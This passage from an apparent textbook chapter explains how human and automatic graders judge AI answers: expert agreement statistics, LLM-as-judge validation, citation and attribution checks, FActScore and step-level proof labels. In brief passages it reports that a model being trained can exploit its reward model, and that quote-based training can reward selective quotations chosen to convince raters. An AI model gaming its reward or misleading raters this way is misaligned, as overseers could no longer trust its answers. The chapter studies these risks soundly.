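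Better questions would remove some disagreement, but perhaps not much, because the labels explain only 3.4% of the variation. The study also found no sign that doctors disagree less when grading within their own specialty, but this evidence is weak because the dataset doesn't record specialties. The researchers inferred each doctor's specialty from the cases they graded, and the most common specialty made up only about 42% of a doctor's cases on average.

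### Comparing doctors across studies

A kappa is hard to interpret without the pass rate, which affects how much agreement is expected by chance. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japan's health system and had two doctors independently judge the same model answers. The two doctors agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts, slightly less often than HealthBench's doctors, but their kappa was 0.51, well above HealthBench's 0.38. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 50%, so the Japanese verdicts must have been almost evenly split between pass and fail. With the same split, HealthBench's 78% agreement would give a kappa of 0.56.

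When nearly everything passes, kappa can be low even though experts almost always agree. In one part of *ENGTRACE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering problems by Gull, Safder and colleagues, three experts reviewed 30 problem templates in electrical engineering. They rejected a template in only five of 90 decisions, and all three agreed on 27 of the 30 templates. Pairs of experts agreed 93.3% of the time, but chance agreement was 89.5%, so kappa was only 0.365. HealthBench's doctors had about the same estimated kappa, although they disagreed three times as often.

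For this reason, several medical studies report macro-F1 instead. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for "met" and one for "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the more common one. Each score is twice the number of cases in which both raters gave that verdict, divided by the number of times the two raters gave it in total. The Japanese doctors' macro-F1 was 0.756. For the Chinese benchmark ClinConsensus, Zheng and colleagues compared two groups of doctors on 82,500 matched verdicts. Macro-F1 averaged 0.772 but ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which model had written the answers.

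The Chinese doctors often disagreed about answers that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to go to hospital or who shouldn't take a drug. A grader who fills the gap from experience will say "met", while one who wants it in writing will say "not met". Similarly, graders in HealthBench nearly all agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split more often on those in between. This is partly arithmetic, because an answer can only have a middling pass rate if its graders disagree.

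### What high-agreement tasks have in common

Engineers judging worked solutions agree far more closely. Gull and colleagues had 15 experts label 300 solutions by five language models, with three experts per solution.

| What the engineers judged | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Final answers | 0.966 |
| Whether the solution reached each required intermediate value | 0.880 |
| Individual steps | 0.781 |

Agreement between engineers was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is used for groups of more than two. Each engineer also relabelled seven solutions blind, and the two sets of labels agreed at a Cohen's kappa of 0.828. The two statistics aren't exactly comparable, but the engineers agreed with their colleagues about steps almost as well as with themselves, which suggests that much of the remaining disagreement came from individual engineers' inconsistency.

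Every problem had an exact answer that an engineer could work out from the information in the question. Most of the mistakes were also matters of fact. Of 178 wrong steps in solutions that still reached the correct answer, 175 were calculation slips. Experts agreed less as the verdict required more judgement, from checking a final number to deciding whether a line of reasoning was sound. GDPval's experts, who compared whole pieces of professional work, agreed only about 71% of the time on a measure that gives half credit for ties.

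The researchers also revised problems that experts objected to. In the first round of review, 22 of the 150 templates were rejected by at least one expert, and it took six rounds before every template had unanimous approval. This is good practice for a benchmark, but people who ask a chatbot about their health don't have three experts revise the question first, so agreement on such a benchmark will overstate agreement on everyday questions.

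### Is disagreement noise or information?

The traditional approach treats disagreement as error and keeps the majority's label. Kraus and Kroll define noise as unwanted variation that obscures the true label, and attribute it to lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and administrative mistakes. HealthBench gives this view some support, since missing context makes doctors disagree with one another, and researchers can often supply that context. The pathologists' diagnoses also support it, because if a specialist reverses a diagnosis on seeing the same slide again, the first diagnosis wasn't a settled professional opinion.

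Critics reply that many disagreements are too regular to be random mistakes. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which raters judged whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings, whereas random mistakes would have let a clear majority emerge. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), over 30% of examples in two preference datasets contain disagreement, and pure error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that certain pairs of raters consistently agreed or disagreed, which random mistakes wouldn't produce.

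Experts may also be unable to explain their standards. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. The researchers used each expert's professional background to edit a small language model so that it would imitate the expert's scores. Adding the expert's written criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine. Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts relied on knowledge they couldn't put into words. However, the experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so they may have described their reasoning inaccurately. A larger model might also have made better use of the criteria.

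Experts disagree partly because their standards differ and partly because their verdicts vary at random. Asking them to grade some items twice would help to tell the two apart. If an expert gives the same verdict again and can defend it, that is evidence of the expert's standards rather than random variation. Gull and colleagues ran this check with seven solutions per engineer, so it doesn't require many items.

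A consistent verdict can still be wrong. A doctor who always accepts paracetamol for a six-week-old consistently contradicts the NHS rule. That shouldn't be treated as a legitimate difference of opinion, whereas two stable views about whether an answer is kind enough may both deserve to count. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that uses raters' backgrounds to filter out careless labels while keeping systematic differences between groups. The model recovered the true labels better than traditional methods in tests on synthetic data, but it can't be used to check whether a group's shared view is correct.

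### Remedies and their limits

**Averaging** removes random disagreement at a predictable rate. If r is the correlation between two single raters, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability R of the average of k raters:

R = k × r/(1 + (k − 1) × r)

R is the expected correlation between this panel's averages and those of another panel of the same size. For yes-or-no verdicts from raters with similar pass rates, kappa is a reasonable substitute for r.

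| Verdicts | One rater | Two | Five | Ten | Raters needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench's doctors (rough estimate) | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 15 |
| Japanese doctors | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 9 |
| Engineers judging steps | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 3 |

As with majority votes, a larger panel doesn't correct a mistake that the raters share, even though R rises. When a question has two defensible answers, the average settles at around 60% "met", which reflects how doctors' opinions are divided rather than the quality of the answer. Most evaluations also have far fewer than 15 raters. In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases have exactly two, so when raters disagree, the result is usually a tie.

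In **adjudication**, someone else settles the graders' disagreement. Gull and colleagues had experts decide 255 disputed steps blind, and Hisada and colleagues resolved their doctors' disagreements in a review carried out mainly by the doctors among the paper's authors. This produces a single label, but the label depends on the adjudicator's standards and doesn't show how close the case was. Without adjudication, disagreements can end up in the rubric. Hisada and colleagues found a HealthBench rubric that gave an answer seven points for stopping a medication and also deducted ten for it, apparently because nobody had reconciled different doctors' criteria.

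Calibration sessions, in which raters grade the same examples and discuss their differences, can correct uneven strictness and clarify vague instructions. The HealthBench figures suggest that evening out strictness would achieve little there, but filling in missing facts before grading looks more promising. These sessions can also lead raters to agree on a bad rule, as in the UCLA study of television violence.

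**Abstention** lets a rater say that a case can't be decided. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) goes further and lets raters select every verdict they consider reasonable. A doctor unsure about "this afternoon" could select both "met" and "not met", whereas a forced choice would hide the doubt. But discarding doubtful cases can distort a comparison between models by removing far more of some models' answers than others'. In ClinConsensus, agreement fell below a macro-F1 of 0.6 on about 28% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, compared with 5% to 7% for the three models with the highest agreement.

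**Reporting the spread** of expert verdicts shows readers where experts disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend separating a model's results on unanimous cases from its results on contested ones, which would distinguish a clear error from siding with a minority of doctors. But developers still have to choose a reward for training, and clinics still have to decide what advice to give. Two verdicts per case are also too few to show much about the spread of opinion.

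### When an automatic grader matches the experts

Researchers often validate an automatic grader by showing that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.1 on HealthBench, and *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) does the same for its graders. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) calls a grader human-like if its average kappa with people is within one standard deviation of the human average of 0.801.

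Checking whether a grader agrees with doctors as often as they agree with each other is a weaker test than it seems. Suppose two doctors give the same yes-or-no verdict on 78 of 100 answers and split on the other 22. The grader's verdict on each split case must match one of the doctors, so even a coin toss on those cases would add an average of 11 agreements per doctor. A grader that matched all 78 unanimous verdicts would therefore agree with the average doctor 89% of the time. It could contradict both doctors on 11 of those 78 cases, possibly including every dangerous answer in the set, and still equal the doctors' 78% agreement with each other.

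Many comparisons also give the automatic grader an easier reference than the experts. Hisada and colleagues' nine automatic graders scored between 0.795 and 0.851 against the adjudicated labels, while the two doctors scored 0.756 against each other. These scores don't show that the graders outperformed the doctors, because adjudication had removed much of the noise from the graders' reference, whereas each doctor was compared with a colleague's unadjudicated verdicts. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports a similar artefact in judgments of task quality. Its best-placed graders appeared to exceed human agreement when compared with the average of three people, but not when the comparison was like for like.

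Averages can flatter a grader a great deal. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the average rank correlation between pairs of 16 experts was only 0.158, partly because nearly all their scores were high. The automatic grader's correlation with the experts' average was much higher. But so would a person's be. The expected correlation between one more expert and the average of k experts is

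r × √(k/(1 + (k − 1) × r))

which comes to about 0.34 for k = 16. That is the figure the grader should have to beat.

An automatic grader can also agree with experts about as well as they agree with each other while being consistently too strict or too lenient. On ClinConsensus, GPT-5.1's macro-F1 with the two groups of doctors averaged 0.759, close to the doctors' 0.772 with each other. But it marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the doctors marked 51.0% and 54.3%. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four automatic graders were all more lenient than the stricter clinician on a sample of 50 answers. Measured agreement also depends on which experts count as the reference. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a grader that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts 51% of the time.

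A stronger test uses planted mistakes, so the right verdict doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Gull and colleagues misstated a rule, criterion or formula in each of 60 clean solutions without changing any numbers. None of four automatic graders labelled more than about a third of these as errors. The researchers also hid 20 defects among the problem templates, and the engineers rejected them in all 60 readings, though these defects differed from the errors in the solutions and may have been easier to find.

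## Checking claims against sources

A crowd rater with the NHS page open could catch the paracetamol error in the advice about the feverish baby. This is verification-based feedback, in which the rater reaches a verdict by carrying out a check. Here the rater compares two pieces of text, which requires careful reading but no medical training.

The catch is that the rater now answers a different question. A passage can back up a claim completely and still be wrong.

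### Support, relevance, completeness and truth

Suppose the parent of the six-week-old gets a third answer, C: "Give infant paracetamol, and see a doctor if the fever lasts more than two days." A quotation from a parenting website (invented for this example) appears below it: "If your baby has a fever, give infant paracetamol. See a doctor if it lasts longer than two days." A rater could ask four questions about answer C.

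| Property | Question | What the rater needs | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Does the passage say what the answer says? | The answer and the passage | Yes |
| Relevance | Does the answer address what the parent asked? | The question and the answer | Yes |
| Completeness | Does it include everything the parent needs to know? | Knowledge of what a full answer contains | No |
| Truth | Is the advice correct? | The best evidence from any source | No |

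Answer C is false even though the source fully supports it. It passes the two tests that a crowd rater can do using only the text on the screen, but fails the two that require more than that text. The value of a support check therefore depends on how often supported claims are true, which depends mostly on the source.

### WebGPT's ten-minute comparisons

OpenAI used this kind of check to train WebGPT, which it built on GPT-3 (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021). The model could copy passages from the web pages it visited, and raters saw these passages beside its answer, with the title and domain of each page. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

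Raters compared two answers at a time. For each answer, they read the references, rated how trustworthy each reference was, and marked how well the references supported each claim. Then they compared the answers on several qualities and made an overall choice. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge. OpenAI didn't require raters to do their own research, which it thought would be difficult and subjective. It told them to give the most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information, ahead of whether it answered the question.

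Each comparison took about ten minutes, so all 21,548 took roughly 3,600 hours. The 56 contractors generally had a university degree and had passed a paid trial.

Raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, counting a tie against a preference as half agreement. Ouyang and colleagues reported almost the same rate, 72.6%, for ordinary rankings. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but there is no sign here that checking references made the overall choice much more consistent, perhaps because that choice still mixed support with usefulness and clarity.

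Most of the raters' detailed marks also went unused. For most of the project, raters could skip everything except the overall choice 90% of the time, and the reward model learned only from that choice. Nakano and colleagues tried training it to predict some of the other marks too, but its accuracy didn't improve significantly. The training data therefore still consisted of preference labels, though the raters could see the evidence when they chose.

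### One quotation per answer

DeepMind's GopherCite made the check quicker by giving raters a single quotation for each answer. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes how software forced the model to copy its quotation word for word from a page found by Google Search. Unlike the models in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, GopherCite couldn't invent a quotation.

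Raters saw a question and two answers, each with a quotation and the title of the page it came from. They didn't see the page's web address and were instructed not to search for anything. Before choosing the answer they preferred, they judged whether each was *plausible*, meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation, and *supported*, meaning the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

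An answer can be supported but implausible, or plausible but unsupported. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does. Raters marked the answer as supported because the quotation contained that claim, but as implausible because it didn't explain why. When asked for the most famous building in Rennes, the model named the cathedral. This was a sensible reply, but raters marked it as unsupported because the quotation described the cathedral only as Catholic and a historic monument.

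In the first round of rater selection, DeepMind had 100 people rate 20 comparisons and kept the 24 who agreed with the researchers at least 85% of the time. The pool eventually grew to 113. Selecting raters for agreement is a good way to get consistent labels, but we learn little from it about how well unselected raters would apply the two tests.

The best versions of GopherCite gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that needed an explanation. On the factual questions, human-written answers with a paragraph from Wikipedia scored 83.5%. When the model declined to answer the 30% of questions on which its reward model was least confident, its scores rose to about 90% on the factual questions and 80% on those that needed an explanation.

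### Red Bull gives you wings

The clearest test of whether supported answers are also true used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions and other false answers. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It also answered that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both false answers as plausible and supported.

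Menick and colleagues had raters judge the same answers in two ways. In the usual procedure, raters saw each answer with its quotation. In the other, they saw the answer without its quotation, beside a list of correct and incorrect answers from TruthfulQA, and judged whether it was truthful and informative.

| Verdict on GopherCite's answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Plausible and supported | 59.3% |
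| Truthful | 22.4% |
| Truthful and informative | 22.2% |

On TruthfulQA, 59.3% of the answers were plausible and supported, but only 22.4% were truthful. At least 36.9% were therefore plausible, supported and untrue, which is more than three-fifths of those that passed the usual check for plausibility and support. The proportion would be much lower on ordinary questions, because TruthfulQA uses questions chosen to invite false answers.

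The raters' comments suggest that they knew these claims, including the one about wings, weren't literally true. The instructions told raters to treat an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false. But the main question was about the quotation, which did include the word "wings", and the training examples hadn't covered slogans or fiction. With answer C, the rater doesn't know the answer and so can't rely on such knowledge.

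Having to quote something may also have pushed the model towards false answers. Many pages debunk the idea that people use only 10% of their brains, and GopherCite answered that question correctly. But few people have written that Red Bull doesn't make wings grow, so there is little to quote in support of the true answer. The original Gopher model, which gave no quotations, was truthful more often than GopherCite (31.0% of the time) but less informative, and about the same share of its answers (21.2%) were both truthful and informative.

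### The "according to" test

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google turned the support check into a general standard, which they called "attributable to identified sources". A statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s".

The test needs a statement that makes sense alone, and many sentences in a conversation don't. If a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, the answer "He was 25 years old" means "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released." The source has to support this fuller version, which linguists call an *explicature*. A passage that gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date would be enough, because the reader can work out his age.

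Rating has two stages. The rater first reads the output and any earlier conversation, without the source, and says whether its meaning is clear. The rater then sees the source and says whether it supports *all* of the information in the output, so one unsupported detail fails the whole output. Rashkin and colleagues found that they had to hide the source at first because raters who could see it were too forgiving of vague sentences, whose gaps the source can help to fill.

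Nine full-time raters with no background in linguistics tested the method, and five of them judged each output. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does.

| What the raters checked | Pairs of verdicts that agreed | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational answers against a document | 89% | 0.76 |
| Conversational answers against a Wikipedia sentence | 88% | 0.79 |
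| News summaries against the article | 89% | 0.69 |
| Descriptions against a table | 92% | 0.74 |

These raters agreed much more closely on whether a source supported a claim than HealthBench's doctors did on medical criteria, where kappa was roughly 0.38. Their verdicts also differed as they should when the model lacked the source. Among outputs with a clear meaning, they judged about 88% attributable when a trained model had seen the document, but only 22% to 25% when it hadn't.

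The raters agreed less well with two of the researchers, who judged 50 examples from each of two tasks and discussed them until they reached a consensus. Alpha was 0.61 for summaries and 0.54 for conversational answers. The researchers tended to be stricter. For instance, one document described a charity founded by "Mayer", and the model's answer was about John Mayer. The raters accepted the answer, but the researchers objected that the document might be about a different Mayer.

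The check became faster with practice. By the end, it took an average of 73 seconds for an answer in a conversation and 264 seconds for a news summary. The summaries seem to have taken longer mostly because the articles were longer.

Rashkin and colleagues intended the standard to measure only attribution, and left the quality of the source and the writing to other measures. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a text is good. A system that copied sentences from news articles scored 99.4%, while the highlights that journalists had written for the same kind of article scored 54.1%, but this doesn't show that the journalists were worse at summarising.

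### Citation recall and precision

An answer with several citations can leave claims without support, or cite pages that don't back up the claims beside them. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) measure these two failures separately in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*.

*Citation recall* is the share of sentences about the outside world that their citations fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their sentence:

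recall = fully supported sentences/all sentences that need support

precision = (citations that give full support + partial citations that count)/all citations

A citation that supports part of a sentence counts only if the sentence's citations together support the whole sentence and none does so alone. This way, a system doesn't lose points for combining two sources that each support half of a sentence.

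Here is an invented four-sentence answer about the baby's fever:

| Sentence | Cited pages | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A baby under three months with a temperature of 38°C needs urgent medical advice. | NHS page | Full support |
| Don't sponge the baby down or give paracetamol at this age. | Bathing leaflet; medicine leaflet | Each supports half, and together they support all of it |
| Some vaccinations can cause a fever. | Travel clinic's price list | No support |
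| Most fevers pass within a few days. | None | No support |

The first two sentences are fully supported, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Of the four citations, one gives full support and two are partial citations that count, so precision is 3/4, or 75%. To combine the two figures, Liu and colleagues use the harmonic mean, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

which comes to 0.60 here. The third sentence is true, as the NICE guideline confirms, but it counts against the answer because the citation is useless. Answer C, with its parenting website, would score 100% on both measures.

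Liu and colleagues asked each of four commercial search products 1,450 questions in early 2023. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The products have changed or disappeared since then, so these percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

Ordinary crowd raters could do the work, though the researchers screened and coached them. The 34 raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for small paid tasks. They spent about four minutes on each answer with citations and earned a dollar for it. For every kind of judgement, pairs of raters agreed more than 82% of the time.

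### Why badly cited answers seemed more useful

Before checking the citations, the same raters said how strongly they agreed that the answer was helpful and informative, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Product | Recall | Precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

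Raters found the product with the most accurate citations the least useful, and the correlation between citation precision and perceived usefulness across products was −0.96. YouChat had the least accurate citations and left almost nine out of ten sentences without full support, but raters found its answers the most useful.

The evidence for this correlation is weaker than its size suggests, because it comes from the averages of only four products. Four unrelated pairs of numbers would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 4% of the time. The usefulness scores also differ by only 0.28 points. The same calculation for recall gives a correlation of about −0.53, which is very weak evidence with four products.

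Liu and colleagues suggest why answers with accurate citations can still get low helpfulness ratings, without assuming that raters prefer falsehoods. Products with higher citation precision tended to copy more closely from the pages they cited. Copied text is nearly always supported by its source, but it may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. The citations were accurate, but raters rightly found the answer unhelpful.

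So part of the gap reflects relevance, which raters could judge correctly from the screen. They couldn't judge that way whether sources supported the claims, and YouChat's high scores show that missing support did little to lower their opinion. A preference label collected at that point would have recorded relevance but largely missed support.

### Splitting an answer into single facts

A sentence is often too large a unit. "She was born in Leeds in 1950 and trained as a chemist" could be right about the city and wrong about the year, and a yes-or-no verdict on the sentence would hide that. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences with more than one piece of information mixed supported and unsupported ones. Their method breaks an answer into *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each against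 a chosen source:

FActScore = facts the source supports/all facts in the answer

A model's score is its average over all the questions it doesn't decline to answer.

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT split each biography into individual facts, and freelancers corrected the splits. Other freelancers then looked up each fact on Wikipedia and marked it as supported, unsupported or irrelevant. A ChatGPT biography contained about 35 facts, and checking one biography cost about $4, or about 12 cents per fact. Two freelancers checked each fact in a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of facts, depending on the system.

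InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. All three were less accurate about obscure people and in the later parts of a biography. These systems are now outdated, but the method is still in use. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same steps and assumptions.

A fact labeled "unsupported" isn't always false. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts and found that individual sentences on Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. Another seven were missing from pages that would probably have mentioned them if they were true, such as a film that didn't appear on an actress's page. Five were subjective statements, and three were mistakes by the freelancers, usually because the fact was on a different page. The other two involved an irrelevant statement and an inconsistency within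 Wikipedia.

The score also gives every fact the same weight. Suppose answer A, the warm one that recommends paracetamol, contains four facts, and the NHS page supports only the statement that fevers are common in babies. It scores 25%. With six more true, harmless facts about thermometers and normal temperatures, all supported by the page, it would score 70% while giving the same dangerous advice. Error annotation with severity weights avoids this, but someone has to know which errors are severe.

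### Letting software do the checking

Checking 6,500 biographies by hand would have cost about $26,000, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic grader that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and uses a language model to check each fact against them. Its estimates of the overall scores had an error rate below 2%, which makes it good for comparing systems. However, an average can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong, if the errors cancel out.

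SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) instead looks facts up with Google Search. *FactAlign* (2024), a project on training models to be more factual, followed SAFE's procedure but replaced Google with Wikipedia to save money. Across answers, its counts of supported facts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, and its counts of unsupported facts at 0.82. The second correlation may be lower because a claim missing from Wikipedia can still appear elsewhere on the web, so the choice of source affects which claims count as unsupported.

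FActScore rewards a model for saying little, since an answer with one safe fact scores 100%. FactAlign's main measure, F1@100, also counts recall, which is the number of supported facts divided by 100, up to a maximum of 1. It combines recall with the share of facts that are supported, using the same F1 formula as for citations. An answer with ten facts, all supported, gets 0.18, and one with 80 supported facts out of 100 gets 0.80. This scoring suits prompts that ask for as much detail as possible, as FactAlign's did, but for a worried parent, ten correct facts would be better than a hundred with 20 errors among them.

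### How a support check goes wrong

Suppose the parenting website's full text begins, "This advice is for babies over three months," but Answer C's quotation leaves that line out. A rater who sees only the quotation, as GopherCite's raters did, will mark the answer as supported, while a rater who reads the page will see that the advice doesn't apply to a six-week-old. Quotations can also mislead by leaving out other sources. Menick and colleagues give the example of citing one study without mentioning several others that failed to replicate it, which a rater won't discover even by reading the whole study.

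Training could make selective quotation more common. GopherCite's reward model received only the quotation that raters saw, not the rest of the page, so it could not penalise a quotation for leaving out a line. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't represent the evidence fairly. Both Nakano and colleagues and Menick and colleagues suggest having an AI opponent look for contrary evidence, an idea related to AI-written critiques.

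Reading the whole page doesn't help if the source itself is poor. WebGPT's raters judged the trustworthiness of references, but the model still sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages, including one it cited to claim that wishes come true by the power of thought. GopherCite used whatever Google returned. A list of approved sources would help in a narrow field. If a clinic accepts only the NHS page and national guidelines, a rater can reject answer C immediately, without any medical knowledge. Menick and colleagues point out that no such list could cover every subject, and that even good sources contain errors.

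Checking claims against sources doesn't detect omissions, whichever sources are used. An answer that says only "Fevers are common in babies", with a correct citation, gets full marks for citation recall, citation precision and FActScore, because all three measures assess only the claims an answer makes. It still takes a rubric or an expert to catch that the answer leaves out the instruction to ring the urgent line.

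Some raters never open the link. Bai and colleagues' crowd raters evidently didn't when they preferred answers with broken links. Citations make an answer look authoritative even when they add nothing, and Min and colleagues found little correlation between whether a statement in PerplexityAI's biographies had a citation and whether it was accurate. Liu and colleagues required their raters to copy any sentences from the cited page that justified a verdict of full or partial support. This makes it harder to approve a citation without reading the page, and it lets a second person review the verdict in seconds.

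A rater can copy out a supporting sentence only when the source has one that states the claim. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a source lists the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a model says the trilogy lasts 558 minutes, a figure that does not appear in the source. To verify it, the rater has to know that these films make up the trilogy, assume that the times all refer to the cinema versions, and add them up, which means checking the model's reasoning as well as its source.

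## Checking reasoning and proofs step by step

The quickest way to judge a model's reasoning is to check only the final answer. A *process label* is a verdict on a single step. Process labels take more work because a rater has to read the argument, but they can catch reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck.

### Two errors that cancel out

Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol syrup to give an older child who weighs 12 kg. The dose is 15 mg per kilogram, and the syrup contains 120 mg in every 5 ml. (The numbers are only for illustration.) A model answers in three steps:

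| Step | The model's working | Correct working | Process label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 15 = 150 mg | 180 mg | Wrong |
| 2 | 120 mg in 5 ml is 20 mg per ml | 24 mg per ml | Wrong |
| 3 | 150/20 = 7.5 ml | 180/24 = 7.5 ml | Depends on the rule |

Both wrong numbers are five-sixths of the correct values, so the errors cancel and the final answer is right. A rater with the reference answer "7.5 ml" would mark the solution correct, and training on that label would reinforce all three steps. If the model then got the multiplication right for an 8 kg child but repeated its mistake about the syrup, it would recommend 120/20 = 6 ml instead of 5 ml.

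Step 3 is awkward to label because the division is correct but uses two wrong numbers. Many projects avoid the problem by having raters stop at the first mistake.

### What step labels gained

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared the two kinds of label in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, using GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. Raters saw a reference solution beside the model's and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it was false, or if the model could no longer reach the right answer without undoing it.

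Uesato and colleagues found that training on final answers alone produced about as many right answers as training with process labels, and needed much less labelling. Among solutions with a right final answer, they reduced the share containing faulty reasoning from 14.0% in the best earlier results to 3.4%. This reduction required either process labels or a reward model that approximated them. Some reward models trained only on final answers did so, perhaps because recognising sound steps is easier than working out the answer.

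Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI collected far more labels for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Raters marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative one. Unlike a label on the final answer alone, these labels confirm that the steps of a correct solution are sound and show where an incorrect solution first goes wrong.

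Raters would have learned little from random solutions, because many contained obvious mistakes. Lightman and colleagues therefore favoured "convincing" wrong answers, which the current reward model scored highly even though the final answer was wrong, so each contained a mistake that the model had missed. They estimated that choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

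The resulting reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60, and lowering one of them to 0.20 reduces it to 0.13. Choosing among 1,860 solutions to each problem, the model picked one with the right final answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, but step labels also did better in a smaller, controlled comparison, in which the large step-trained reward model provided the labels instead of human raters.

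This test checked only final answers, so the syrup solution would have passed. The result shows that step labels help find right answers, but it is only indirect evidence that the chosen reasoning was sound.

### From steps to whole arguments

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks as close to saturated. Step labels became less popular for training. DeepSeek trained its R1 model in 2025 mainly with automatic rewards, such as whether the final answer was right. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1*, gives three reasons for not using a step-level reward model: steps are hard to define in general reasoning, it is hard to decide at scale whether a step is correct, and the model being trained can easily exploit the reward model. DeepSeek still considered such reward models useful for choosing among finished solutions.

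Rewarding final answers works only if there is a final answer to check. Proof problems usually don't have one, because the question gives the statement and the proof has to show *why* it is true. Recent projects have therefore gone back to judging reasoning, but often with one verdict on the whole argument and a written account of where it fails. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), for example, experts scored whole proofs, and DeepSeek trained a grader to match their scores and list each proof's faults. A further check penalised the grader for listing faults that weren't there.

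*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) is the largest open collection of such verdicts. It contains 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. The 13 judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, or had reached the last stages of selection for it. They finished in four weeks, averaging roughly 15 verdicts per judge per day.

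The judges marked each proof as correct or incorrect, explained why, and could attach comments to particular sentences. They had the official solution when there was one. After a pilot with about 300 proofs, the researchers settled on guidelines for how many omissions and small slips a correct proof could contain. Judges could abstain if a proof was too convoluted or outside their expertise. They could also mark a verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of proofs.

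Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. About 43% of the proofs in the collection were correct, so chance agreement is about 51% and kappa is roughly 0.80, twice the estimate for HealthBench's doctors. Unlike the doctors' disagreements, most of these arose because one judge had overlooked an error, a problem that clearer instructions can't fix.

Dekoninck and colleagues used the agreement rate to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. If each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

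0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

which gives p of about 5%. But two judges may well miss the same subtle error, so the true rate could be higher than 5%.

### Right answers without valid proofs

The corpus also shows how often the problem in the syrup example occurs in practice. For 112 competition problems with final answers, the researchers kept only solutions that ended in the right answer, and the judges then checked the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini lost only 8% of its accuracy while o3 lost almost 30% and fell to 59.5%.

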